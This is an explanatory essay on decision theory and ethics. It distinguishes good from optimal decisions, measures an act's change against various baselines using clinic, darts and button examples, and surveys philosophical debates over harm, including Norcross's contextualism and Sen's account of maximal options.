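# Good and optimal decisions: how the change an agent brings about is measured and compared

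## What makes a decision good and what makes it optimal

A decision is good, as the word is used here, when it makes things better by some standard of value. It is optimal when nothing else the agent could have done would have had a better result by that standard. A good decision can therefore fall well short of optimal, and an optimal one can make things worse if every option does, although people often use "optimal" as just a stronger word for "good". Moral philosophers rely on the distinction when they ask what people ought to do, as do decision theorists and statisticians when they compare ways of acting under uncertainty.

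### Options, values and a baseline

Take an agent who faces several options, meaning actions open to her in the situation, of which she will take exactly one. Each option leads to an outcome. A standard of value, V, gives each outcome a number, higher for better. V might count lives saved, or money, or people's welfare, and since these standards can rank the same outcomes differently, a decision is only ever good or optimal by one standard or another. The last ingredient is a baseline: a state of affairs with which to compare the outcome. For now suppose that each option has one certain outcome, and write V(a) for the value of the outcome of option a. The change that a brings about is then

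change(a) = V(a) − V(baseline).

An option is good if its change is positive and bad if its change is negative. It is optimal if no available option has a higher value. How far an option misses the optimum is its shortfall:

shortfall(a) = V(best available option) − V(a).

The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the option is optimal. This assumes that a best option exists and that V can compare all the options, which is not always true. If two options tie for best, both are optimal.

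In an invented example, a clinic manager has four options. Her standard of value is the number of days of illness the clinic prevents each month, and her baseline is leaving things as they are.

| Option | Days prevented | Change | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Open on Saturdays | 140 | +40 | 30 |
| Hire a nurse | 170 | +70 | 0 |
| Cut hours | 80 | −20 | 90 |

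Opening on Saturdays and hiring a nurse are both good, but only hiring a nurse is optimal. Opening on Saturdays prevents 40 more days of illness a month than before, which is 30 fewer than hiring a nurse would prevent. Change and shortfall add up to 70 in every row because they are the achieved and missed parts of the largest possible change, V(best available option) − V(baseline).

Showing that a decision is optimal takes more information than showing that it is good. The manager needs only two numbers, 170 and 100, to show that hiring a nurse is good, but to show that it is optimal she needs all four and must be confident that she has not overlooked a fifth option.

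The philosopher Broome gives a reason to measure goodness against a baseline instead of calling some outcomes simply good. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), he argues that anything one can say with "good" one can also say with "better than". He suggests that when we judge an action or event good, we usually compare it with how things would have gone without it. To call it a good thing that a friend remembered the corkscrew is to say that forgetting it would have been worse. Width, by contrast, can't be fully reduced to comparisons. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wide compared with a typical river, but "an electron has no width" involves no comparison, because width has a zero of its own.

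Whether this works for everything of value is contested. Broome spends much of the paper on a hard case, the value of a whole life, where an "empty" life containing nothing good or bad looks like a natural zero. The comparative reading is much easier to accept for decisions, but it leaves open which comparison to make. The baseline could also be the situation before the decision, or the course someone else would have taken.

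The size of the shortfall matters as well as whether there is one. Traditional consequentialism counts an act as right when its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative, and counts all other acts as wrong. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, points out that one wrong act may be almost optimal and another catastrophic by comparison. In the clinic example, Saturday opening and cutting hours are both wrong by the traditional test, although their shortfalls are 30 and 90 respectively. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, asks a related question, which is why rightness should be all or nothing if the good an act produces relative to its alternatives comes in degrees.

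### A fixed baseline cancels out

Suppose the manager changes her mind about the baseline. A neighbouring clinic of the same size prevents 150 days a month, and she decides to measure herself against that. The changes become −50, −10, +20 and −70. Saturday opening, which was good, is now bad. But hiring a nurse still comes out ahead of Saturday opening by 30, exactly as before. For any two options a and c,

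change(a) − change(c) = [V(a) − V(baseline)] − [V(c) − V(baseline)] = V(a) − V(c).

When we subtract the change one decision brings about from the change another brings about, a fixed baseline cancels out. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect which decision is optimal or how far any other decision falls short of it, though it does affect which decisions are good.

The baseline need not be known or constant, as long as the decision does not affect it. A game in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) illustrates this. A player faces three coins, either one dime and two pennies or one penny and two dimes, and has to guess which kind the odd coin is. A wrong guess costs her 8, and for a fee of 1 she may look at one coin first. Separately, she pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

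Savage defines the loss, or shortfall, as the income she could have attained had she known the facts, minus the income her act brings. It is calculated separately for each way the facts might be. He notes that the tax and the bonus are irrelevant to it because her decision does not affect them. Suppose she guesses without looking. If the odd coin is a penny and she guesses right, her act is optimal, with a shortfall of zero, but it counts as bad when judged against her starting wealth because she ends up 10 poorer. If the coin is a dime and she guesses wrong, she ends up 12 richer, so her act counts as good by that standard even though it was a mistake with a shortfall of 8.

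(Other authors call this quantity "regret". Savage avoided the word because he thought it charged with emotion, and liable to suggest that the person always finds out what she missed.)

The cancellation requires every option to have the same baseline, and one well-known test breaks this condition. Gustafsson argues in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (2018) that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, compared an act's consequences with those of not performing it. In *Binary act consequentialism* (2024), Gustafsson defends this test, by which an act is right provided that leaving it undone would not have led to a better outcome. The baseline for each act therefore depends on what the manager would do instead. Suppose she is going to open on Saturdays, and would otherwise leave things as they are. Saturday opening then scores +40 (140 against 100), while hiring a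 nurse scores only +30 (170 against 140), because she would open on Saturdays if she did not hire. Ranking the options by these scores would put Saturday opening first, although hiring prevents 30 more days of illness, so changes measured from different baselines are not fit for ranking options. Gustafsson's test avoids this mistake because it uses only the sign of each comparison, and both acts pass.

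### When the best option is a bad one

Now suppose the clinic loses part of its funding, so the manager can no longer leave things as they are. She has two options, which would prevent 80 and 60 days of illness a month. Compared with the old level of 100, these are changes of −20 and −40. The first option is optimal, with a shortfall of zero, but it is bad because its change is negative.

"x is better than y" does not seem to imply that x has any value. *Detaching Betterness From Value* takes this as its starting hypothesis. A ranking only places the options relative to one another, so even the best of them may fall below the baseline. Broome makes a similar observation about lives. Someone who had ranked every life from worst to best might still not know which ones it is good that people live, because answering that requires comparing a world with the life in it to a world without it, and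 the ranking contains only lives.

An optimal decision cannot be bad when the baseline is one of the options. An optimal option is at least as valuable as every available option, including the baseline, so its change is zero or more. If the original manager could only leave things as they are or cut hours, leaving things as they are would be optimal but neither good nor bad, because the change would be zero.

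The assessment depends heavily on whether the baseline is available. A critic who blames the manager for the 20 lost days assumes she could have kept the old level of service. If she could not, the funding cut caused that loss, and her decision affected only the 20 days between 80 and 60. So even if every option is bad, that is a poor reason to be indifferent about which one to take.

### What has to be measured

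The example so far has used counts of days, which are easy to work with as numbers. Many standards of value have no such convenient unit, which raises the question of how much of the framework still applies without one.

Judging whether an option is good or optimal requires only an ordering of outcomes. The manager needs to know whether an option's outcome is better than the baseline and whether any available outcome is better still, but not by how much. The ordering must include the baseline. If the baseline is not an option, ranking the options alone will identify the optimal one but not which ones are good. Numbers are a convenient way to represent the ordering. According to a standard theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by numbers, higher for more preferred, if and only if the preferences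 are complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B, and B as A, then C is at least as good as A). Any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

The sizes of changes and shortfalls, however, depend on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. If we relabel the clinic's outcomes from worst to best as 1, 2, 3 and 4, Saturday opening has a change of 1 and a shortfall of 1, so it seems to go halfway to the optimum. If we relabel them as 1, 2, 9 and 10, it seems to go seven eighths of the way. The order stays the same, so the same options are good and the same one is optimal. If the numbers represent only order, there is no fact about how far Saturday opening falls short.

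In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens classified scales by which transformations leave them intact. Values on an ordinal scale, like the hardness of minerals, can be relabelled in any way that keeps their order. Values on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, can only be multiplied by a positive constant and have another constant added. A ratio scale, like length, has a true zero, so its values can only be multiplied by a positive constant. Comparing the sizes of changes and shortfalls requires at least an interval scale. If V is replaced by kV + m, with k positive, every change becomes k times as large, and m cancels in the subtraction. Hiring a nurse therefore brings a change 1.75 times as large as Saturday opening does (70 against 40), whatever the unit and the zero. Saying that hiring is 1.7 times as good as leaving things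 alone (170 against 100) would require a ratio scale. Similarly, the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense, since calendars start at different points, but one period of time can be twice as long as another.

Days of illness are a count with a true zero, so the clinic's figures pass every test. If the manager ultimately cares about her patients' welfare, the figures pass only on the assumption that preventing any day of illness adds the same amount of welfare. A day of flu may well be worse than a day of a mild cold, so Saturday opening might add more welfare by preventing 40 extra days of illness than the nurse would by preventing 70.

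In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (2021), Bonanno distinguishes whether a person could have done better from how much regret to assign. To assign an amount of regret, he postulates a utility function on an interval scale. In one of his examples, three actions pay $10, $30 and $18 in a certain state of the world. If utility equals money, their shortfalls from the best action are 20, 0 and 12. If utility were instead the square root of the money, so that each further dollar counted for less, the shortfalls would be about 2.3, 0 and 1.2. The second action is best either way, but the first action's shortfall rises from about 1.7 times the third's to almost 1.9 times.

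### Averages over uncertain outcomes

Most decisions have uncertain outcomes. The usual method is to calculate the expected change by multiplying each possible change by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the 170 days for hiring a nurse were a probability-weighted average. With probability 0.8, the manager finds a good recruit and the clinic prevents 190 days a month. With probability 0.2, the post stays empty, the search has used part of the budget, and the clinic prevents only 90. Against a baseline of 100, the possible changes are +90 and −10, so the expected change is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70.

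Comparing options by their averages also requires an interval scale, even if we only want to know which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each with even chances. One yields outcomes numbered 2 or 4 and the other 0 or 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.5 and the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better. Stevens conceded that researchers often average ordinal scores anyway and get fruitful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are, which is unknown for an ordinal scale.

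One can build an interval scale from gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 3/4. This assumes that she values a gamble at its probability-weighted average. The zero is also arbitrary, since Amsterdam could equally have been 1 and Cardiff 5, with Bangkok at 4. A positive utility therefore does not make an option good without a further baseline. The method also does not put two people on a common scale. Cardiff might be wonderful for one traveller and only the least bad option for another with identical preferences, so a manager who wants to add up changes in welfare across her patients needs some further basis for comparing them.

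## What a decision is compared with when it is called good

The clinic manager measured her options against leaving things as they are, which could mean the clinic as it stood before she decided or as it would have gone on if she had done nothing. Both baselines were 100 days of illness prevented a month, so it didn't matter which she used, but the two differ when a situation is changing anyway. We could also compare her choice with what would have happened if she had been absent altogether or had not done that particular thing, or with an alternative that the people discussing it have in mind.

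Philosophers have argued over these baselines mostly in accounts of harm and benefit. The comparison has the same form there, with V measuring one person's welfare. An act benefits her if its change is positive and harms her if its change is negative. This means harm all things considered, so a briefly painful vaccination does not usually count as harm. Many of the test cases come from Norcross, who argues in *Good and bad actions* (1997) that consequentialists have no satisfactory account of what makes an action good.

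### The state before the act

Comparing the outcome with the state just before the act shows whether things got better or worse over time. *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility* (Norcross 2008) describes a case where this comparison gives the wrong answer. A patient is dying and his suffering is growing. His doctor gives him the best drugs she has, which remove the pain of the illness entirely. Their side effects cause him more suffering than he had before, but far less than the illness would have caused. He ends up worse off than before he took the drugs, but she has plainly helped him.

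Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's suffering is 3 now and would rise to 9 without treatment but only to 5 with drugs. The treatment is bad compared with his state beforehand (a change of −2) but good compared with no treatment (a change of +4).

All the doctor's options share the same starting state, so this baseline still cancels out, and treatment correctly comes out 4 ahead of no treatment. Only the verdict "bad" is wrong, because the comparison includes a decline that the doctor could not have prevented. The opposite error is also possible, since a doctor who slows the recovery of a patient who was getting well anyway would score a positive change.

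Some philosophers still defend using the person's earlier state as the baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* adds a causal condition, so that an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. That would excuse a doctor when the illness causes the whole decline. It is less clear that the condition helps with Norcross's patient, because the drugs have removed the pain of the illness and the remaining suffering is a side effect of the drugs.

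### The agent doing nothing

If we compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, we measure the difference she made by acting. By this measure, the doctor's treatment is good. Immerman (2022), in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends this baseline for harm, arguing that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing at all. If you dislocate a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver, you have benefited her, because she would have died had you done nothing.

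Norcross's main case against it is in his book *Morality by Degrees* (2020). *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) describes the case in order to dispute it. A scientist is about to torture a victim when a visitor stumbles in. In her honour, he hands her the controls, which are a hundred buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing within thirty seconds, the victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 causes slightly less pain, 98 slightly less again, and so on down to 0, which causes none. She presses 99. If the number on each button stands for the level of pain, with 100 for pressing nothing, her act has a change of +1. Norcross finds it incredible that she has benefited the victim, when she could have spared him all pain by pressing 0.

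Another difficulty is that doing nothing always produces a change of zero, so it can never be bad. Immerman accepts this. He holds that a man who walks past a drowning child because he does not care has failed to benefit the child but has not harmed him, and that the same is true of someone who adopts a dog and neglects it. He adds that a failure to benefit can be far worse than a minor harm, such as treading on a stranger's foot. His view is consistent, but it makes the sign of the change a poor guide to how seriously we should take a decision.

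The baseline of doing nothing also gives wrong verdicts when an agent does two things at once. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, imagine a man who kicks someone very hard while singing him a nice song. Had he not sung, he would still have kicked. Suppose the kick is worth −10 to the victim and the song +4. The victim ends up at −6, but would have been at 0 if the man had done nothing to him. The singing therefore counts as a harm, which is absurd. With a softer kick (−4) and a nicer song (+10), the victim ends up at +6, and the kick counts as harmless.

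One repair would compare doing only the act in question with doing nothing. This handles the kick and the song, but Johansson and Risberg raise another case against it, in which someone injects a person with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. The repaired test counts each injection as a harm, even though the person receives both and feels pleasure.

These cases matter less when we are judging whole decisions. If we treat everything the man does at that moment as one option, kicking while singing has a change of −6, which is a sensible verdict. Johansson and Risberg grant that a claim about someone's total effect may be plausible, but they think it is much less interesting than a claim about particular acts. That is fair if the subject is harm.

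### The agent being absent

An agent's absence often leads to the same outcome as the agent doing nothing. If the visitor had never walked in, the scientist would have watched the victim suffer at level 100, so the change from pressing 99 is again +1.

Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, separates the two baselines by adding another person, Back-Up, who is nearby and wanders off after seeing the visitor at the controls. If the visitor had not been there, Back-Up would have had the choice and pressed 0. The outcome of the visitor pressing 99 is still 1 better than if she had done nothing, but it is 99 worse than if she had been absent.

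The absent baseline measures the difference between having this agent in the position and having whoever would otherwise fill it. This is sometimes useful, for instance when the clinic's owners ask whether they hired the right manager, but it is a strange way to judge what the agent does once she is there. With Back-Up waiting nearby, even pressing 0 has a change of zero, so a visitor who spares the victim all pain counts as having done nothing good. And since the agent cannot choose to be absent, her best option may count as bad. If the visitor's lowest button were 1 and only Back-Up could press 0, pressing 1 would be optimal but would still have a change of −1.

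In some cases, though, thinking about the agent's absence makes a verdict easier to accept. In an earlier example from Johansson and Risberg, a man asks an expert which golf clubs to buy for a friend's birthday. She recommends an excellent set, and he buys it. If she had not recommended that set, she would have recommended a cheaper one, which would have left the friend much worse off. But if she had not responded at all, the man would have bought an even better set out of ignorance. Compared with doing nothing, her advice harmed the friend. Johansson and Risberg still find that verdict counterintuitive, but they now concede that it is defensible. The man would have bought a present even without her, and her advice left the friend worse off than that present would have.

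### The nearest situation without the act

Perhaps the most natural reading of "it made things better" is that things would have been worse if the agent had not done it. Broome's corkscrew example works this way. Philosophers usually compare the actual outcome with the outcome in the most similar situation where the act does not take place. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account of harm. It explains how death can harm someone who would otherwise have had a good life ahead of her. It also handles the kick and the song easily, because there would still have been a kick without the song.

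The problem with this baseline is that what would have happened instead depends on the agent. An earlier version of Norcross's button case has ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9. Pressing a button kills that number of people, and pressing nothing lets ten die. The agent is a misanthrope who at first meant to press nothing, so that all ten would die. She presses 9 because she enjoys being personally involved in other people's misfortunes and thinks that pressing a button would be killing, while holding back would merely be letting die. She never considered any other button. If she had not pressed 9, ten people would have died, so by this baseline her act was good.

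In another of Norcross's cases, a violent man flies into a rage at a cheerful greeting and chokes the woman who greeted him, permanently damaging her voice. By this baseline, choking her counts as a benefit, because he would have torn off her arms if he had not restrained himself with techniques he learned in anger-management classes.

Eggleston rejects most of Norcross's argument but finds this part convincing and generalizes it. The more malevolent a person is, the worse the thing she would otherwise have done, and the more easily her cruel act counts as a benefit. Conversely, a kind person's helpful act can count as a harm. Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with a few kind words. By this baseline the words harmed her, because if he had not said them, he would have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up even more.

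The baseline can also move when nobody's character is involved. In a case of Carlson's, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and a miss wins nothing. You can hit either board, but you are not good enough to hit the ring at will. If you hit board 1, the nearest situation in which you don't is one where the dart lands slightly to the side, in the ring. If you hit board 2, the nearest situation in which you don't is a miss. So

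change(board 1) = 1,000 − 1,200 = −200,

change(board 2) = 100 − 0 = +100.

Winning $1,000 would harm you, while winning $100 would benefit you. Yet you have no reason at all to aim for board 2.

A fixed baseline would cancel, but here each option has its own. If we write b(a) for the baseline of option a, then

change(a) − change(c) = [V(a) − V(c)] − [V(b(a)) − V(b(c))].

In the darts case, board 1 really beats board 2 by 900, but the second bracket is 1,200, so the order reverses. Comparing each act with its own omission, as in Bentham's test, leads to the same kind of reversal.

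Carlson anticipates the reply that a throw missing board 1 might have hit the ring and might have missed everything. Hitting board 1 would then be neither a harm nor a benefit. But hitting board 2 would still be a benefit, and that result is hardly better.

Another possible solution is to compare an act with what the agent would otherwise have chosen to do, ignoring unlucky throws. Carlson answers by adding board 3, worth $2,000, and board 4, worth nothing. Hitting board 1 has a change of −1,000 if you would otherwise have aimed for board 3, and hitting board 2 still has a change of +100 if you would otherwise have aimed for board 4.

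Carlson considers a more radical repair that makes the best available alternative the baseline for everyone. This baseline is fixed, so the reversals disappear, but so does the distinction between good and optimal. An act's change becomes the negative of its shortfall, so it can never be positive, and an act counts as a benefit only if no alternative would have been better.

Norcross has a case that makes this hard to accept. An agent can bring ten people out of a burning building, one at a time. Every trip is dangerous, unpleasant and exhausting, but she could save all ten. She saves nine and then stops, burned and worn out. Compared with the best she could have done, her change is −1, yet few people would conclude that her rescue was bad.

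The nearest-situation account still has supporters. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that it allows a harmful act to leave the agent better off than a beneficial one would. Feit (2022), in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, replies by appealing to plural harm, which is harm that several events do together. Even if that saves the account as a theory of what "harm" means, the changes still can't be used to rank options, and the player should still aim for board 1.

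### An alternative fixed by the conversation

Norcross himself proposes that no single baseline is correct, because "good" and "harm" refer to different baselines in different conversations. He suggests that an action is good if and only if it is better than the appropriate alternative, and that it harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have. The conversation determines which alternative is appropriate, much as the day someone says "today" determines which day the word refers to.

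He gives the example of a father who writes a will leaving his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything. If the conversation has been about the son's plans for investing the whole estate, it seems natural to say that the father harmed him. If it has been about how badly the son treated his father, and how he deserves nothing, it seems natural to say that the father benefited him. Both remarks can be true, because half is worse than everything and better than nothing. (The do-nothing baseline would settle the matter in favour of harm, whatever anyone had been discussing.)

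The way an act is described can also change what we compare it with. Suppose a rich man who never gives more than $1,000 a month to charity had intended this month's money for a dam in a drought-stricken village. He gives it to homeless people in his own city instead, and twenty children die because the dam is delayed. If we are asked whether his donation to the homeless was good, we probably compare it with leaving the money in the bank. But if we are asked whether it was good to divert the money from the village, we compare it with giving the money to the dam.

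This baseline measures whether an act meets the standard people apply when they discuss it. Norcross thinks that in most conversations about the burning building, the appropriate alternative is to rescue nobody, or perhaps one person, so even rescuing three is good. As long as a conversation keeps to one alternative, the baseline cancels out when we compare options, but it would not if we took each option's change from a different conversation.

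Mentioning an alternative is not enough to make it an appropriate comparison. Norcross imagines comic-book fans who have spent hours fantasising about their leader having Spiderman's powers. He arrives late, having sat in traffic on the way to help his grandmother up after a fall. They tell him that he harmed her, since he could have swung there between the buildings. Norcross suggests ruling out alternatives that the agent could not have taken.

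That filter does not help with the violent man, who was capable of doing worse. As Immerman points out, anyone who tells that story mentions the worse alternative, and we still judge that the choking was a harm. If tearing off her arms is the appropriate alternative, the account wrongly implies that the choking was not a harm. If it isn't, we need to know why not, but Norcross declines to give a detailed account of how conversations determine which alternative is appropriate.

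### The verdicts on pressing 99

The table applies each baseline to the visitor who presses 99, assuming the victim is in no pain before she acts. The change is the baseline pain minus 99.

| Baseline | Pain in the baseline | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the act | 0 | −99 | Bad |
| Visitor does nothing | 100 | +1 | Good |
| Visitor absent, scientist carries on | 100 | +1 | Good |
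| Visitor absent, Back-Up takes over | 0 | −99 | Bad |
| Nearest situation, visitor would otherwise have pressed nothing | 100 | +1 | Good |
| Nearest situation, visitor would otherwise have pressed 0 | 0 | −99 | Bad |
| Alternative fixed by the conversation (pressing 0) | 0 | −99 | Bad |

If the victim were already suffering at level 100, the verdict in the first row would be "good", with a change of +1. The two rows for the nearest situation differ only in what the visitor was otherwise inclined to do, and the crueller visitor gets the better verdict. The shortfall is 99 in every row because she could always have pressed 0.

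### The exchange in *Utilitas*

In 2025 the journal *Utilitas* published several articles on Norcross's book, with his replies. Eggleston defends the do-nothing baseline and the absent baseline equally, and accepts their implication that pressing 99 benefits the victim.

Eggleston answers Norcross's reasons for denying that the visitor benefited the victim. The act led to agony, but so did the dying patient's drugs, and they were a benefit. The visitor could have pressed 0, but that only shows that she could have benefited the victim much more. Eggleston also says that none of the hundred options is harmful in this case, though it is tempting to assume that some must be, including the worst button. We can call the visitor a monster and still say that she left the victim slightly better off.

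He then reverses the case. Someone will enjoy extreme pleasure if the visitor presses nothing, slightly less if she presses 99, and none if she presses 0. She presses 99. If we copied Norcross's reasoning, we would say that she benefited him, because her act led to extreme pleasure and she could have pressed 0. Yet it seems clear that she took away a little of his pleasure. This is a good objection to the reasoning, but not to Norcross's account of harm. Pressing nothing is both the best option and the inactive one here, so the conversational context would probably make it the appropriate alternative, and her act would again count as a small harm.

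Eggleston uses his other variation to challenge the account itself. He adds eleven buttons to the original case. Button 100 brings the same agony as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 bring increasing agony. The visitor presses 99 as before. If that is still a harm, it seems odd to class it with 101 to 110, since they leave the victim worse off than pressing nothing and 99 leaves the victim better off. If it is now a benefit, adding worse buttons that nobody presses has changed the verdict. Norcross replies that pressing 0 is as easy and safe as ever, so people in practically every conversation would still compare 99 with 0 and call pressing 99 a harm. This keeps his verdicts consistent but leaves a clash of intuitions about whether the original act was a harm.

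His better argument is that Eggleston's verdict makes no difference to the choice. Once we know what each button does, and that all are equally easy to press, we know that pressing 99 was the second-worst thing the visitor could do. Calling it a "benefit" does not make it any better, and Eggleston himself insists that it does her no credit. This argument seems right about choosing, but people also ask about harm afterwards, to decide whether one person owes another compensation. Eggleston mentions tort law as an area that needs a definite answer, and there the choice of baseline can matter a great deal.

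Norcross and Eggleston also disagree about what the word "harm" means. If Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and that claim was true, but the act was not a harming." Eggleston thinks this is as absurd as saying, "Yesterday I said the act took place in Colorado, and that claim was true, but the act did not take place in Colorado." Competent speakers know that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on the context, but nobody seems to think that the meaning of "harm" does.

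Norcross answers that the sentence is fine if it quotes yesterday's words, just as "it happened here" can be true in one town and false in the next. Speakers have not always noticed such shifts. Many people once thought standards of politeness were universal, but it is now widely accepted that they vary. He also argues that the Back-Up case shows that the do-nothing and absent baselines can't both be what people mean by "harm", so Eggleston too must say that many speakers misunderstand the word. I would call this a draw, since any exact definition of harm will surprise somebody.

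In *From contextualism to contrastivism in moral theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong asks who or what decides the appropriate alternative, a question Norcross left open. The person who acts, a speaker who later comments on the act, and an audience that hears a recording of the comment may all have different alternatives in mind. Paying attention to an alternative doesn't make it appropriate. If a defence lawyer tells the jury that his client did a good deed because he killed only three people when he could have killed five, the jury has to consider what he says, but killing five is still not a suitable comparison.

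Norms do not obviously settle what a decision should be compared with either. If the norm is what people usually do, the standard for the burning building could drop because most firefighters are lazy. If the norm is an institution's rule, the institution may be a violent gang. A moral norm would exclude these cases, but then the account would rely on a moral judgment, which is the kind of judgment it was supposed to explain.

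Sinnott-Armstrong would rather people name the alternative whenever they call a decision good or bad. For example, it was good to save nine people instead of eight, and bad to save nine instead of ten. Both statements are true, and neither requires anyone to decide which alternative is the appropriate one. He suspends judgment on whether saving nine was simply good.

Immerman objects that, on views of this kind, almost any act is a harm compared with one alternative and not with another. Giving a needy person $100 is a harm compared with giving $200, and a gruesome murder is a benefit compared with a more gruesome one. That is true, but it is a problem only if we call an act a harm or a benefit without saying what we are comparing it with, since saying that a murder was better than a more gruesome one does not defend it.

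A more practical worry is that the view's advice is disappointing. A donor who asks whether to give $1,000 learns that she should give it instead of $100, and that she should not give it instead of $10,000. Sinnott-Armstrong admits that she may find this answer unhelpful, but he thinks it is less open to dispute than a plain yes or no. Enough comparisons of this kind also rank all her options, so if one is best, the ranking shows which.

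Norcross replies that their positions are very close. By "the appropriate alternative" he means one option that sets the standard, so that anything better than it counts as good. In his example, two people discuss an agent who saved seven of the ten. They agree on every comparison, but one calls the act good because saving seven was as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and the other calls it bad because she expected ten. Norcross compares them to people who disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different standards of height in mind. A speaker can mean something true even if the listener takes it to mean something false.

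This explains how the two can misunderstand each other, but not whose expectation is reasonable. In the lawyer's case, Norcross could say that no jury reasonably expects a man to kill five people. But what counts as "reasonably" then depends on a moral judgment, which is what Sinnott-Armstrong was worried about.

### Whether "good" means more than "better than"

If we knew the value of every option and every baseline in the table, we could say which options are better than which baselines, and by how much. Calling an option "good" would add information only if one baseline were correct whatever our purposes.

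The best baseline seems to be what would happen if the agent did nothing. It is the same for all her options, does not depend on her character, and gives sensible results for the doctor and the violent man. But it gives the wrong result for the man who lets a child drown, at least if we want "bad" to cover what he did, and it runs into problems with simultaneous acts. Even where it works, calling an act good only means that it is better than one specific alternative, doing nothing.

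"Good" therefore seems usable only as shorthand for a comparison. The shorthand often works well, because different baselines tend to lead to the same verdict in ordinary cases. Norcross's example is poking someone in the eye with a sharp stick, which counts as a harm in almost any conversation. If an outcome is better than every baseline that anyone might reasonably propose, we can call the decision good without saying which baseline we mean. The rescue of nine people does not quite meet this condition, because someone might propose rescuing ten as the baseline. In cases like that, we should say which baseline we are comparing the outcome with.

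The same caution applies when we compare decisions made in different situations. Norcross claimed in 1997 that a consequentialist cannot, strictly speaking, judge one action better or worse than another performed by a different person or at a different time. Suppose one rescuer saves nine of ten people from a fire, and another saves all three people from a smaller fire. The first rescuer did better compared with rescuing nobody (+9 against +3), but the second did better compared with the best that each could have done (0 against −1), and the facts of the two fires don't determine which comparison to use.

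## When no option is the best

So far, an option has counted as optimal if no available alternative is better. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes this from being at least as good as every alternative, though the two sound the same. He calls an option maximal if it meets the first condition and optimal only if it meets the second. "No alternative yields more" therefore describes a maximal option. To avoid using "optimal" in two senses, "best" will refer here to Sen's stricter notion.

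Every best option is maximal. Every maximal option is also best if the standard of value gives each outcome a number, because if V(c) is not higher than V(a), then V(a) is at least as high as V(c). But a maximal option may not be best when the standard leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, because "c is not better than a" then no longer implies "a is at least as good as c".

### A life and two prizes

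Suppose an agent can save a stranger's life, take a prize of $110 or take a prize of $100. Her standard of value counts lives and money separately and has no rate of exchange between them, so one outcome is at least as good as another only if it has at least as many lives saved and at least as much money. (Most people would put the life first, of course. The standard is artificial, to keep the structure simple.)

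| Option | Lives saved | Money | Is another option better? | At least as good as every other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the life | 1 | $0 | No | No |
| Larger prize | 0 | $110 | No | No |
| Smaller prize | 0 | $100 | Yes, the larger prize | No |

Saving the life and taking the larger prize are both maximal, but no option is best.

Unranked options are different from tied ones. If the life were exactly as good as $100, then $110 would be better than the life, and it isn't. No set of numbers can represent this ranking, because the ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. The shortfall is also undefined, since it measures the distance from a best option and there is none.

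Some changes can't be measured as positive, negative or zero. Suppose the baseline is that the agent does nothing and automatically receives the $100. Choosing the larger prize then brings about a positive change. But saving the life is neither better than the baseline, nor worse, nor equally good, so her decision to save it is neither good, bad nor neutral. We can only list the parts of the change, which are one more life and $100 less.

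If the baseline is instead that the stranger dies and she gets nothing, saving the life and taking the larger prize are both good, though still unranked against each other. The baseline can therefore determine whether a change has a sign, as well as which sign it has. When the baseline is one of the options, a maximal option still can't be bad, but its change may have no sign instead of being zero or more.

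### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

Sen gives a more realistic case. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent one of these but not both. After thinking as carefully as anyone could, he might still conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Sen does not see this as a failure to answer, since Ashraf has considered the comparison in both directions and answered no each time. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs, and he may be sure that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria. The lack of a common unit for cities and lives does not by itself explain the difficulty, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without one.

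Sen calls this incompleteness assertive, because it is a conclusion. Incompleteness is tentative when more information or thought might settle the ranking but the decision can't wait. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. For both kinds of incompleteness, he recommends taking any maximal option. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so it had reason to eat one of them.

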